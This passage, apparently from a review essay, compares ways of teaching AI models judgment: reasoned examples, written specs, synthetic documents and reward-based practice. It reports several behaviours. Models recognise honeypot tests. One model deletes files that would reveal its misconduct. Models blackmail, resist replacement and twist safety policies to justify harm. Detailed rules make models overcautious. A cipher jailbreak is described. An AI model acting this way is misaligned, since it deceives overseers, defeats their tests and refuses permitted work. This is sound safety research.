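This supports the idea that a model can learn from reasons. But demonstrations that combined a refusal with reasons still led to more false refusals than demonstrations that gave only reasons. So part of the gain came from leaving out the stock phrase "I can't help with that", which the model learns to overuse even when an explanation is added.

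### Recognising the test

A model can also score well on a honeypot test because it detects the test. The most direct evidence on this comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025 and which are the only released models trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training cases. These models differ in many other ways, so honeypot training may not be the only cause.

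A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model took a deceptive action twice across about 52,000 honeypot prompts. It also reports that the model often said it might be in a test. In one set of 100 scenarios very similar to its training data, the model said this more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.

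To find out whether the suspicion was causing the good behaviour, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the model associated with ideas such as fiction, fakery and testing. They then suppressed one pattern at a time while the model responded to those 100 scenarios. The model mentioned tests less often. Suppressing most of the patterns either didn't raise the rate of misbehaviour or raised it to between 1 and 5%, but in the worst cases it reached 8 to 9%. Suppressing ten random patterns produced no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't simply due to interfering with the model.

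In one scenario, the model could delete files that would reveal its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. With one of the patterns suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Apparently a model's suspicion that it is being tested can influence what it does even when it doesn't mention that suspicion, so testers can't solve the problem by discarding the responses that mention it.

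Still, recognising tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any of the suppressions. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in all 50 responses, but its misbehaviour rose to only a few percent with suppression, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in only 10% of responses and never misbehaved, with or without suppression.

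The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 16.6% of the institute's test scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained its low rate of deception. Anthropic suspected that this awareness was linked to its expanded safety training, which covered behaviour broadly similar to what was being tested.

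Training on advice seems like a natural way to avoid this, because it contains no honeypots for the model to learn to spot. Anthropic took this approach with Opus 4.5. According to the system card, Anthropic used no honeypot-like prompts and included conversations in which a user has a convenient but unethical way out of a problem. The results were mixed, and by the end of training Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5 had. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it tried to make the model reason about the motives behind a prompt, and one possible motive is to test the model. Teaching a model to reason more carefully may therefore also make it more likely to suspect a test.

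But the suspicion seemed to matter less. Suppressing it left Opus 4.5's behaviour unchanged in two of the honeypot tests and made blackmail slightly more common. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a forum post, tentatively suggests that a model trained this way relies less on the thought of a test to remind it to behave well. That is plausible, but Anthropic used somewhat different methods on the two models, and the suppression didn't completely stop Opus 4.5 from mentioning tests. The system card for the later Claude Opus 4.6, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, notably cooperation with harmful requests.

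All this makes perfect scores hard to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues write that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Yet Anthropic declined to publish full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 itself. According to a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the model recognised the scenarios so often that the company didn't trust the tests to represent real situations. By the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had stopped using these tests as its main evidence about this kind of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer scenarios and found that later Claude models still intervened without permission, though openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs of one scenario.

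Recognition might also account for the drop from 15% to 3%. The model in that experiment finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data can't have included it. The model could still have identified the set-up as suspicious, and training it to examine situations at length might have made that more likely. Training on difficult advice also improved results on the broader assessment, which counts against this explanation, but a model can recognise an automated assessment too. Repeating the suppression experiment on the models trained with brief and with full reasons would help settle the question.

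### Attempts on other models

Anthropic designed the training, ran the tests and sells the model, so results from other groups are especially valuable. Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash. They listed the traits they wanted the model to have. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated user prompts that called for those traits, answered them with the relevant trait in its system prompt, and revised its answers in a separate conversation. The researchers then removed the system prompt before training, as Anthropic had.

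The training conversations were single requests for difficult advice, and the researchers chose four safety tests that looked quite different from them. In the first, Gemini played a therapist while another model, playing a client, tried to get it to confirm a delusion. In the second, Gemini had to meet a performance target without breaking the rules. The third was a version of the honeypot tests, and in the fourth, an auditor model spent five turns trying to make Gemini violate one of its traits. Fine-tuning improved the results on all four, by amounts the researchers call mild to significant, without much loss of ability.

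This is good evidence that the general method works outside Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the value of giving reasons, because the researchers didn't compare responses with and without them. They came to share Anthropic's view of the final rewrite. They advise teams on a budget to save the most expensive model for the critique and rewriting, though this advice is based on their impression, not a controlled comparison.

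They also ran into a problem that anyone writing worked examples for a model should expect. To teach Gemini to handle vague requests, they wrote examples in which the assistant asks for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". The researchers built a tool to find such patterns across a whole dataset. They found, for instance, that over a fifth of their training responses opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise. After they removed those responses and retrained the model, it opened 41% of its answers this way, down from 52%, but its score on the delusion test was about the same. So a model can copy the form of its examples in ways that safety scores don't measure, and it can presumably copy a form of ethical reasoning as easily as an opening sentence.

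In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, Taichiro Endo (2026) found a wider gap between reasoning and behaviour. He used 50 moral dilemmas, each with a resolution based on universal principles such as justice and human dignity. Reasoning of this kind is the last of six stages in the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. Endo fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on the resolutions. He then trained each model to prefer the resolutions to its own first answers using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one.

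All of the models learned to talk like principled reasoners. On 20 new dilemmas, their average stage rose from 4.5–5.1 to 5.6–6.0. Endo then gave them 40 prompts that asked them to play a character who was allowed to deceive people to survive or gain power. After training, the rate at which GPT-4o went along with the deception fell from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese, the language of the training dilemmas, and from 45% to 22.5% in English. The two Llama 3 models still went along with it on 87.5% and 75% of the prompts. The larger Qwen3 model's rate rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, a difference of six prompts that could easily be due to chance.

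Endo concludes that Qwen3 learned to use ethical language to justify deception, but his published example is weak evidence for this. When the model was asked for a plan to maximise its power and influence, its proposals included promoting ethical AI by working with people. The model could simply have been following its instructions, using vocabulary from its recent training.

The comparison between models isn't fair either. Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, which he believes adjusts all of the model's parameters, but he trained only a small set of added parameters for Llama 3 and Qwen3. GPT-4o had also written the example resolutions, so it was learning from its own work. Either difference could explain why it did best. The paper also shows signs of carelessness, with notes in its reference list that some entries are merely plausible. Even so, the Llama 3 results are a warning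 against judging this kind of training by what a model writes about ethics. Those models gave principled answers to dilemmas they had never seen, but then helped plan deception when the prompt allowed it.

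## The case for teaching models the rules and principles directly

A set of examples always fits more than one principle. An assistant that declines to use Ines's password might be following the principle that nobody should sign for a colleague without consent, or a much cruder rule to refuse any request that mentions a password. A thousand similar examples would fit both equally well. People who favour teaching rules and principles directly conclude that developers should state the principle they have in mind, so the model doesn't have to guess it from cases.

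OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, argues that models trained on labelled examples have to infer the behaviour their developer wants, which takes a lot of data and still leaves them poor at telling acceptable behaviour from unacceptable behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues expect this problem to be worst when the intended lesson is a complex principle.

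Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a learner is trying to work out from a set of examples D whether principle A or principle B lies behind them. Then

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The ratio in the first brackets compares how well the two principles predict the examples. If they predict them equally well, the ratio is 1, and the learner favours A over B just as much as it did before seeing any examples. More examples of the same kind won't change that. The developer can either add cases for which A and B predict different responses, such as the second version of the login request, or change the odds the learner starts with. Supporters of document training want the right principle to be the more likely one before fine-tuning begins. Language models don't explicitly do this calculation, but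 it's a fair picture of that aim.

### Rules and explained principles

Developers can state what they want as a rule or as an explained principle. "Never use one person's login on behalf of another" is a rule. The corresponding principle might be that people take a signature to mean a particular person has checked the document, so an assistant should care whether that person agreed. The principle requires more interpretation than the rule, but it also covers cases where a delegation form has expired or nobody can find it.

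OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says rules should be specific enough that, given a realistic prompt, a reader could write a response that another reader would recognise as clearly allowed or clearly not. "Be honest" fails this test because it doesn't settle what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness. Rules that pass let the public tell whether a surprising response is a fault or intended, and give testers something definite to measure.

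Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes a more political argument in a personal essay, *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026). He thinks Anthropic's list of the benefits of rules leaves out one of the most important, which is that people can debate a rule, decide on it, and then all follow it, including those who disagreed. OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to its Model Spec for this reason. Barak wants models to behave like human judges, who use common sense to interpret the law in situations that lawmakers didn't foresee. He doesn't expect smarter models to need fewer rules, and points out that human societies have kept adding laws.

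This argument is about who should decide how models behave, so training experiments can't refute it, even if they show that models learn badly from rules. OpenAI makes the related point that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics but can't determine which trade-offs to make between people's values.

Anthropic's argument for explaining principles to a model is largely a prediction about how the model will learn. Askell and colleagues imagine training Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this wouldn't benefit the person. They worry that Claude would generalize from this and come to see itself as the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Explaining what the rule is for is supposed to prevent this. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had previously used a simpler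 list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response.

In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI both combine rules with judgment. Askell and colleagues accept firm rules where mistakes would have severe consequences, where the model's own judgment may not be reliable, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model. OpenAI's Model Spec includes lists of considerations to weigh, such as whether an action can be reversed. When Barak tried the same prompts on ChatGPT and Claude, the responses were more similar than different. So it's hard to learn which approach works better by comparing the companies' products. Experiments that vary what the developer wrote give more useful evidence.

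### Reasoning from a written policy

Deliberative alignment is a hybrid of rules and reasoned demonstrations. OpenAI developed it for its o-series models, which reason in a private chain of thought before they answer. Guan and colleagues start with a model trained only to be helpful, without safety data. They give it a request that raises a safety issue and put the relevant part of OpenAI's policy in the system prompt, so that it refers to the policy as it reasons. A reward model, also given the policy, scores the results, and the researchers discard the low-scoring ones.

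They then delete the policy from the system prompt, as Anthropic's researchers later did with their temporary instructions, and fine-tune the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model can predict the reasoning well only by learning what the policy contains. Finally, they train the model on further requests with reinforcement learning, and the reward model again checks its answers against the policy.

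OpenAI published an example in which a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police can't find him. He writes the question in a simple letter-substitution cipher and asks for a reply without the decoded text. In its chain of thought, the o1 model decodes the question, recognises the cipher as an attempt to get round the policy, recalls that it shouldn't help people evade the law, and refuses.

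Earlier methods also relied on written policies, but developers used them only to decide which answers to label as good. The model learned from those labels without being trained on the policy's text. Under deliberative alignment, the reasons in the training data come from the policy, and developers can generate as many examples as they like without paying people to write them.

o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at refusing malicious requests without also refusing harmless ones. However, o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training. Most obviously, it thought before it answered, so this comparison can't show how much the written policy contributed. In 2026 OpenAI described the method as helpful but not a complete solution to models learning the right answers for the wrong reasons.

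Other groups have adapted the idea. *STAR-1* (2025) pairs each request with a written policy for its category of harm and has the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 work through both. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that training on reasoning from explicit guidelines makes models rely less on superficial shortcuts and generalise better.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, found that small open models resisted attacks better after training on a short code with example cases than after training on detailed rules. They had a model reason through 500 requests twice, once using a detailed safety code for the type of harm and once using a few illustrative cases and a very short code, which told it to reflect on things like social norms and the law. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on each version and then attacked them with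 automatically reworded harmful requests. On a measure of how much useful detail the models gave the attacker, Llama 3 scored 38.4 with no safety training, 33.9 after training on the detailed code and 27.5 after training on cases. Deepthought, a small reasoning model, scored 69.3, 67.5 and 66.0. The models also lost less of their helpfulness on harmless requests when trained on cases.

These differences are mostly small, and both versions included some kind of rule. The clearer result is that detailed codes make models overcautious. When Jin and colleagues put the full code in the prompt, all the models they tested became less helpful with harmless questions, such as how to cut jobs at a company. The smaller Llama model also became easier to trick than it was without a code. This may not hold for much more capable models, which are better at applying long instructions. But at least for weak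 models, adding rules doesn't necessarily make the intended principle clearer.

### The cheese experiment

Deliberative alignment teaches a policy through conversations in which a model applies it. Li and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, add a separate stage to teach the principles first. They train a model on varied synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, including what the developer wants and why. They call this stage, which is a form of document training, model spec midtraining. They then fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

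Researchers tested whether documents can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They wrote conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable, accessible things, because they like things associated with America, or because they just like those cheeses.

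They then wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

The two copies ended up with different values. The copy trained on documents about affordability consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible things in areas the conversations never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The copy trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and then given only general assistant training, without the cheese conversations, showed these values less strongly.

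This directly demonstrates the original problem. The examples were identical, so they can't explain why the models diverged. In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents changed the starting odds, and the examples left those odds unchanged. The examples still mattered, perhaps because they showed the model that it should itself express the values in the documents.

But the experiment was an easy test of the documents. The cheese conversations fit both explanations equally well, whereas a company's safety training includes many kinds of data, some of which may support the wrong principle. Good behaviour also sometimes requires a model to give something up, which preferring a cheaper painting does not.

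### Documents and examples together in honeypot tests

Li and colleagues tested a harder case on two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their honeypot tests resembled Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The model had harmful options, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger, and had to accept its own replacement to behave well.

For this experiment, they wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment, and why a model that knows so little about its situation shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about coming to an end. After training the models on the documents, they fine-tuned them on simple conversations with a single question and answer, which looked nothing like the tests.

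They compared this with fine-tuning on conversations alone. The stronger version of that comparison used conversations with a written chain of thought, following the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. These are reasoned demonstrations, except that the reasons come in the model's private working. The average rates of misbehaviour were:

| Model | Before this training | Reasoned examples alone | Documents and examples |
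|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Li and colleagues write that neither the documents nor the examples came close on their own. That is clearly true for the older Qwen2.5, but examples with reasoning alone removed about three-quarters of Qwen3's misbehaviour, so the documents contributed much less for that model. Qwen3 can write long chains of thought before answering, so it may already have been better at learning from such examples.

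On both models, documents followed by examples without a chain of thought worked better than examples with one. This matters to developers who would prefer not to train directly on a model's private reasoning. They want to read that reasoning to catch bad intentions, and training a model to produce good-looking thoughts might make those intentions harder to spot.

The documents also added about 41 million tokens of training material, so more examples might have worked just as well. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents the same. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a given rate of misbehaviour. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples had no chain of thought, but only about 10 times fewer when they had one. With enough chain-of-thought examples, Qwen3 almost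 never misbehaved, with or without the documents.

This could mean that documents mainly reduce the amount of data needed, and that a developer with plenty of good reasoned examples doesn't need them. It could also mean that the test had become too easy to show a difference between the two. Li and colleagues mention both possibilities and say that harder tests are needed. They ran this part of the study only once per setting, so the ratios are approximate.

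The spec also closely matched the test, since it was about self-preservation and the scenarios pushed the model toward preserving itself. As with Anthropic's difficult-advice conversations, the results are good evidence of transfer to a new format (long tasks with tools), but not of transfer to unrelated moral problems.

### Reasons compared with more rules

Li and colleagues also used document training to compare stating rules with explaining them. They wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first stated the rules and the behaviour they required, without explaining them. The second added the values and motives behind each rule. The third broke each rule down into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used equal amounts of training data for each spec and then ran the same honeypot tests on the Qwen models.

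Both longer specs reduced misbehaviour compared with the bare rules, and two predictions held up. Supporters of explanation had predicted that a model that knows why a rule exists can work out what to do when the rule doesn't apply neatly, while supporters of detailed rules had predicted that more specific instructions would cover more situations.

Explanations did have one clear advantage, which was that they reduced policy misuse the most. This is the researchers' term for reinterpreting safety policies to justify doing harm, which some models trained on the bare rules had started to do. In the login case, a model with a rule about protecting the company from regulators might argue that the rule requires it to use Ines's password before midnight. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it fell from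 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

Reasons plausibly help because someone who twists a rule usually keeps to its wording while defeating its purpose, which is harder when the purpose is written next to it. A subrule blocks only one way of twisting the rule. The finding also complicates the usual view that rules are harder to argue a model out of, since some of these models reasoned their way out of following theirs.

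The experiment suggests that a developer who has already written some rules and has room for more text may do better to explain them than to subdivide them. It doesn't show that Anthropic's approach is better than OpenAI's, since neither company publishes rules without explanations. The policy-misuse figures also depend on the researchers' interpretation of the models' reasoning, and they cover only one family of scenarios and two models from the same developer.

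### Documents and stories about Claude's constitution

Anthropic has used document training on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that their difficult-advice conversations worked because they taught ethical reasoning. If so, they thought, teaching the model the whole constitution should also help, and they expected documents to suit this better than conversations. A model learns most of its facts from ordinary text in pretraining, and mainly learns how to use them from conversations.

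Kutasov and colleagues tested this by converting their documents into chat form. For each document, Claude wrote a question that a user might ask about the assistant's values, and a lightly rephrased version of the document served as the reply. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. On open-ended questions about values, both sets of models did nearly equally well. The researchers suggest that training on the chats could teach a model that assistants invent things when users ask about this subject, but they say they don't fully understand the result.

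They also wrote stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, to correct what the model had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. In one experiment, they took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then gave it general training as an assistant. It misbehaved significantly less in honeypot tests than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or anything like it.

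A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, emphasised something like good mental health. The AI characters set boundaries, keep self-criticism in proportion and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes their thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered, or whether any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

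On its own, training on a large, well-constructed mixture of constitution documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% of runs. These figures aren't comparable with those for Anthropic's example conversations, which are averages across three tests and came from a model that had already had safety training. The document experiments started from models with very little safety training, which is probably why the initial rate was so high.

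A story in which an AI faces a hard choice, thinks it through and acts well is very close to a worked example. The main difference is that the model reads the story as text about a character and doesn't practise it as its own reply. So the success of these stories is evidence for explaining the reasons behind good behaviour, but not clearly for stating principles in the abstract.

A model might also learn to recite the constitution without being influenced by it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing many experimental models, and found that those with better factual recall also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test. This is reassuring, but the models had also been trained on different amounts of material, and more training could improve recall and behaviour separately. More worryingly, the researchers also found that models gave different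 answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can learn a good deal about Claude's values and still not entirely treat them as its own.

Later training could also erase the effect. To check, the researchers took several versions of a small Claude model, some trained on constitution documents and one not, and put them all through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make models harmless. The versions trained on the documents started ahead and stayed ahead. Kutasov and colleagues say the documents and the rewards worked better together than they would have expected from either alone. However, the rewards were designed to encourage the same kind of behaviour as the documents, so this was an easy test of whether the effect lasts.

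### OpenAI's null result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published two months earlier, in March 2026, was much less encouraging. It describes training a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on roughly 230,000 synthetic documents. These contained 340 million tokens, about eight times as much text as Li and colleagues used. The documents were papers, news articles, textbook chapters and stories about AIs that face a choice and behave well. A second copy of the model was trained on the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and a third was trained on neither set.

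All three models then went through the kind of training OpenAI uses to make models good at reasoning, which is fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so that any difference in the models' behavior would come from the documents.

On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the copy that had read about good AIs did best and the copy that had read about bad AIs did worst, as expected. The difference was smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less like the documents. In more realistic conversations, the two copies that had read documents mostly did about equally well. In tasks where the models worked alone, such as impossible coding problems that test whether a model will cheat, all three had similar scores on average.

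Oddly, models trained on either set of documents did at least as well in the conversation tests as models trained on neither, and on one broad test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. OpenAI suggests that reading either set may make misconduct more noticeable to the model, and so easier for later training to discourage. If that is right, some of the benefit Anthropic attributes to stories about well-behaved AIs might come from any text about AI ethics. Anthropic could test this by training a model on stories about badly behaved AIs. OpenAI's suggestion can't fully explain how documents work, because in the cheese experiment their content clearly determined what the models learned.

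The blackmail test was a partial exception to the null result. The copy trained on text about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on text about bad AIs, and both behaved better than the copy trained on neither. This slightly supports Anthropic's findings on the test that Anthropic used most.

The two companies also tested different things. OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, in invented situations. They included the AIs' reasons for their choices, so a lack of reasons isn't the explanation. Anthropic's documents described who Claude is and what its developer wants from it. OpenAI's didn't describe a spec for the model itself, so a model could learn from them that some AIs behave well without learning that it is one of those AIs.

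The training that followed the documents differed even more. Li and colleagues followed their documents with conversations in which the assistant acted on the spec, and found that the documents alone had far less effect. OpenAI left that step out, so its result is close to what one would expect from their experiment. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to maths and code problems, which did not reinforce whatever the model had learned about ethics. On most of the conversation tests, OpenAI's models improved during reinforcement learning regardless of their earlier document training, and reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents.

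I would be wrong to treat this as a refutation of document training.

OpenAI calls its results preliminary, remains interested in other versions of the method, and lists documents about a model's own spec as something to try next. The study does show that a lot of uplifting text about AI isn't enough.

### Getting documents to work

The Google DeepMind researchers who trained Gemini 3 Flash on difficult advice also trained it on documents they wrote, including blog posts, emails, research papers and forum threads, that describe a Gemini with the traits they wanted. Their results fall between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The documents improved results on most of their safety tests, often adding to the gains from conversations. But the team saw no benefit for many weeks, and some early versions badly damaged the model's abilities.

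Their early models could also list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Documents were much better than conversations at teaching a model to state the traits, but conversations changed its behavior more reliably. The team suspects it helps to explain how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them. With a bare list, the documents forced traits into situations where they didn't belong, and the model could learn to display them everywhere. The team didn't test this separately, but it fits Li and colleagues' finding that explanations improve on bare rules.

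Later training can undo what a model learns from documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compared documents about compassion for animals with question-and-answer pairs on the same theme. The documents worked better at first, but their advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated assistant examples. That initial advantage may have come partly from quantity, since the documents supplied about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the answers only about 0.2 million. Examples that contradict the documents do more damage. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) overrode a principle taught through documents by changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour a rival principle.

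## The case for practice with rewards

During supervised fine-tuning, a model always continues from the words of a demonstration, so it never has to deal with its own mistakes. Once people start using it, it has to continue from what it has just written. If it begins its reply to the login request with "Sure, I'll sign in as Ines", it has had little training in what to do next, because the assistant in the demonstrations never starts that way. Mistakes also become more likely as tasks get longer. A model that goes wrong in 1% of steps will go wrong at least once in about 63% of hundred-step tasks.

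In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, so its training covers the mistakes it tends to make. Supporters of practice with rewards think learners acquire skill this way. Some research on students supports them, though only for a particular kind of practice.

### Students who fail first

*Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes lessons in which students attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it. The students nearly always fail, and the teacher then explains the solution. In one experiment, 133 ninth-graders in Singapore learned about standard deviation, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. In the familiar half of the lesson plan, the teacher went through worked examples, students solved a similar problem after each one, and the class discussed their errors.

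The other classes started with a problem about football. Students saw how many goals three strikers had scored in each of 20 years and had 40 minutes to invent a formula to determine which player was most consistent. The three players had the same average and the same range, so the obvious measures couldn't separate them. Groups came up with about six solutions each, but no group found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked reliably. The teacher then compared their attempts and taught the standard method.

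On a test the next day, students who had failed first could calculate standard deviations about as well as the others, but they were better at explaining why the formula has its form, repairing flawed formulas, and solving problems on a related idea they had not been taught. Students who had produced more solutions also learned more, although this could partly be because better students think of more solutions.

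Kapur and a colleague later combined 166 comparisons, with more than 12,000 participants, of attempting problems before instruction and after it. They found that attempting problems first improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and by up to 0.58 when lessons closely followed their design. It made essentially no difference to students' skill at carrying out procedures. The design requires problems that students can make some progress on and that let them see for themselves where an attempt falls short.

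That is a respectable effect, and much of it is on transfer, where the original algebra experiments found no benefit from worked examples. But Kapur and Roll say there is little evidence from outside mathematics and science, and that the method has been less effective for general skills that apply across subjects. Judgment is probably closer to those general skills than to a specific concept such as standard deviation.

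Researchers who favour worked examples reply that many of these studies changed more than the order of the lesson. In some, the two groups had different teachers or did different tasks. In *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019) ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned students and varied only the order. The students, aged about ten, had to work out which light bulbs were most efficient from the energy each bulb took in and the light it gave out.

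Ashman and colleagues chose this task because it has many parts that a student must consider together. They counted eight parts, while working memory can process about four at once. In the first experiment, with 64 students, those who heard the explanation first did better on similar problems and equally well on transfer problems. The second experiment, with 71 students, added another step to the problems, and those who heard the explanation first did better on both types.

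These results are more compatible with Kapur's than they seem. His combined analysis also found no advantage to trying first for children in the second to fifth grades, and Ashman's students were in Year 5. Chen and Kalyuga (2020) suggest in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first* that the better order may depend on how many things a student has to keep in mind, which falls as they learn more. Zhang and Sweller (2024) suggest something similar about investigations in science lessons in *Instructional sequences in science teaching*. So older students working on problems they partly understand may well benefit from trying first, while beginners with a complicated task probably won't.

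Both sides give students the solution at some point. Kapur and Roll say explicitly that failure helps when instruction follows it. Productive failure is therefore a reason to attempt a case before studying a worked example, but only a weak reason to rely on practice alone. A model in reinforcement learning usually gets a score for its failed attempt and never sees what it should have written.

### From eight attempts to one update

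A common form of reinforcement learning for language models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and training compares each score with the average for the group. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, give the central formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, Aᵢ, is the advantage. Training makes a response's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and advantages further from zero have more influence. The method also limits how far one update can move the model from the version that wrote the responses.

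In the login case, the five responses that used Ines's password each scored 0, the two flat refusals 0.4 each and the message to her manager 0.9. The average score is about 0.21 and the standard deviation about 0.31. The five bad responses therefore each have an advantage of about −0.69, the flat refusals +0.60 and the best response +2.22.

So training reinforces the flat refusals too, because most responses in the group scored lower. As the model improves, perhaps to the point where six responses refuse flatly and two write to the manager, the average rises to about 0.53 and a flat refusal counts as a failure. A fixed set of demonstrations can't adjust to what the model currently gets wrong.

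The method's weakness is that it needs some attempts to score higher than others. Suppose a problem's answers are scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the model gets it right 1% of the time. The chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. In those groups, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

This kind of practice works best on problems that the model sometimes gets right, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all fail or all succeed. If its success rate is 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a success. At 10%, 57% of groups contain both successes and failures. At 99%, all eight attempts usually succeed.

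When Lin and colleagues trained models on two puzzle games, the models struggled to earn any reward at first, so the researchers briefly fine-tuned them on demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning.

A model whose eight attempts all fail with the same score is much like Sweller's beginner, whose search turns up no good solution to learn from. The model is better off in that a fruitless search uses only computing time, but it is worse off than the students in Singapore, who could look at a bad formula and see that it failed to separate two strikers. Eight equal scores contain no such information, so uniform failure is never productive with this method.

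Ethical cases are less likely to produce eight equal scores, because a grader can give partial credit. A rude refusal might score slightly below a polite one even if both are poor. But the formula divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If four responses score 0.10 and four score 0.12, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had scored 0 and half had scored 1. When all the attempts are bad, the model may learn mainly from the grader's minor preferences or from noise in its scores.

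### Rewarding good character

OpenAI has published the most extensive test of whether practice with rewards can teach something like judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. They had a language model write realistic conversations that called for each trait in twelve areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with a list of what a good response should do and what mistakes it should avoid, and a grader used the list to score the attempts of the model being trained.

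In one conversation, important visitors will tour a warehouse in 50 minutes, and the director wants the lights on its robots to look brighter. That requires new software for 620 robots, most of them in the middle of a job. In a good response, the AI model avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances. If an update is unavoidable, the model limits it to a few robots on their chargers, plans how to reverse it, and acknowledges that some risk remains.

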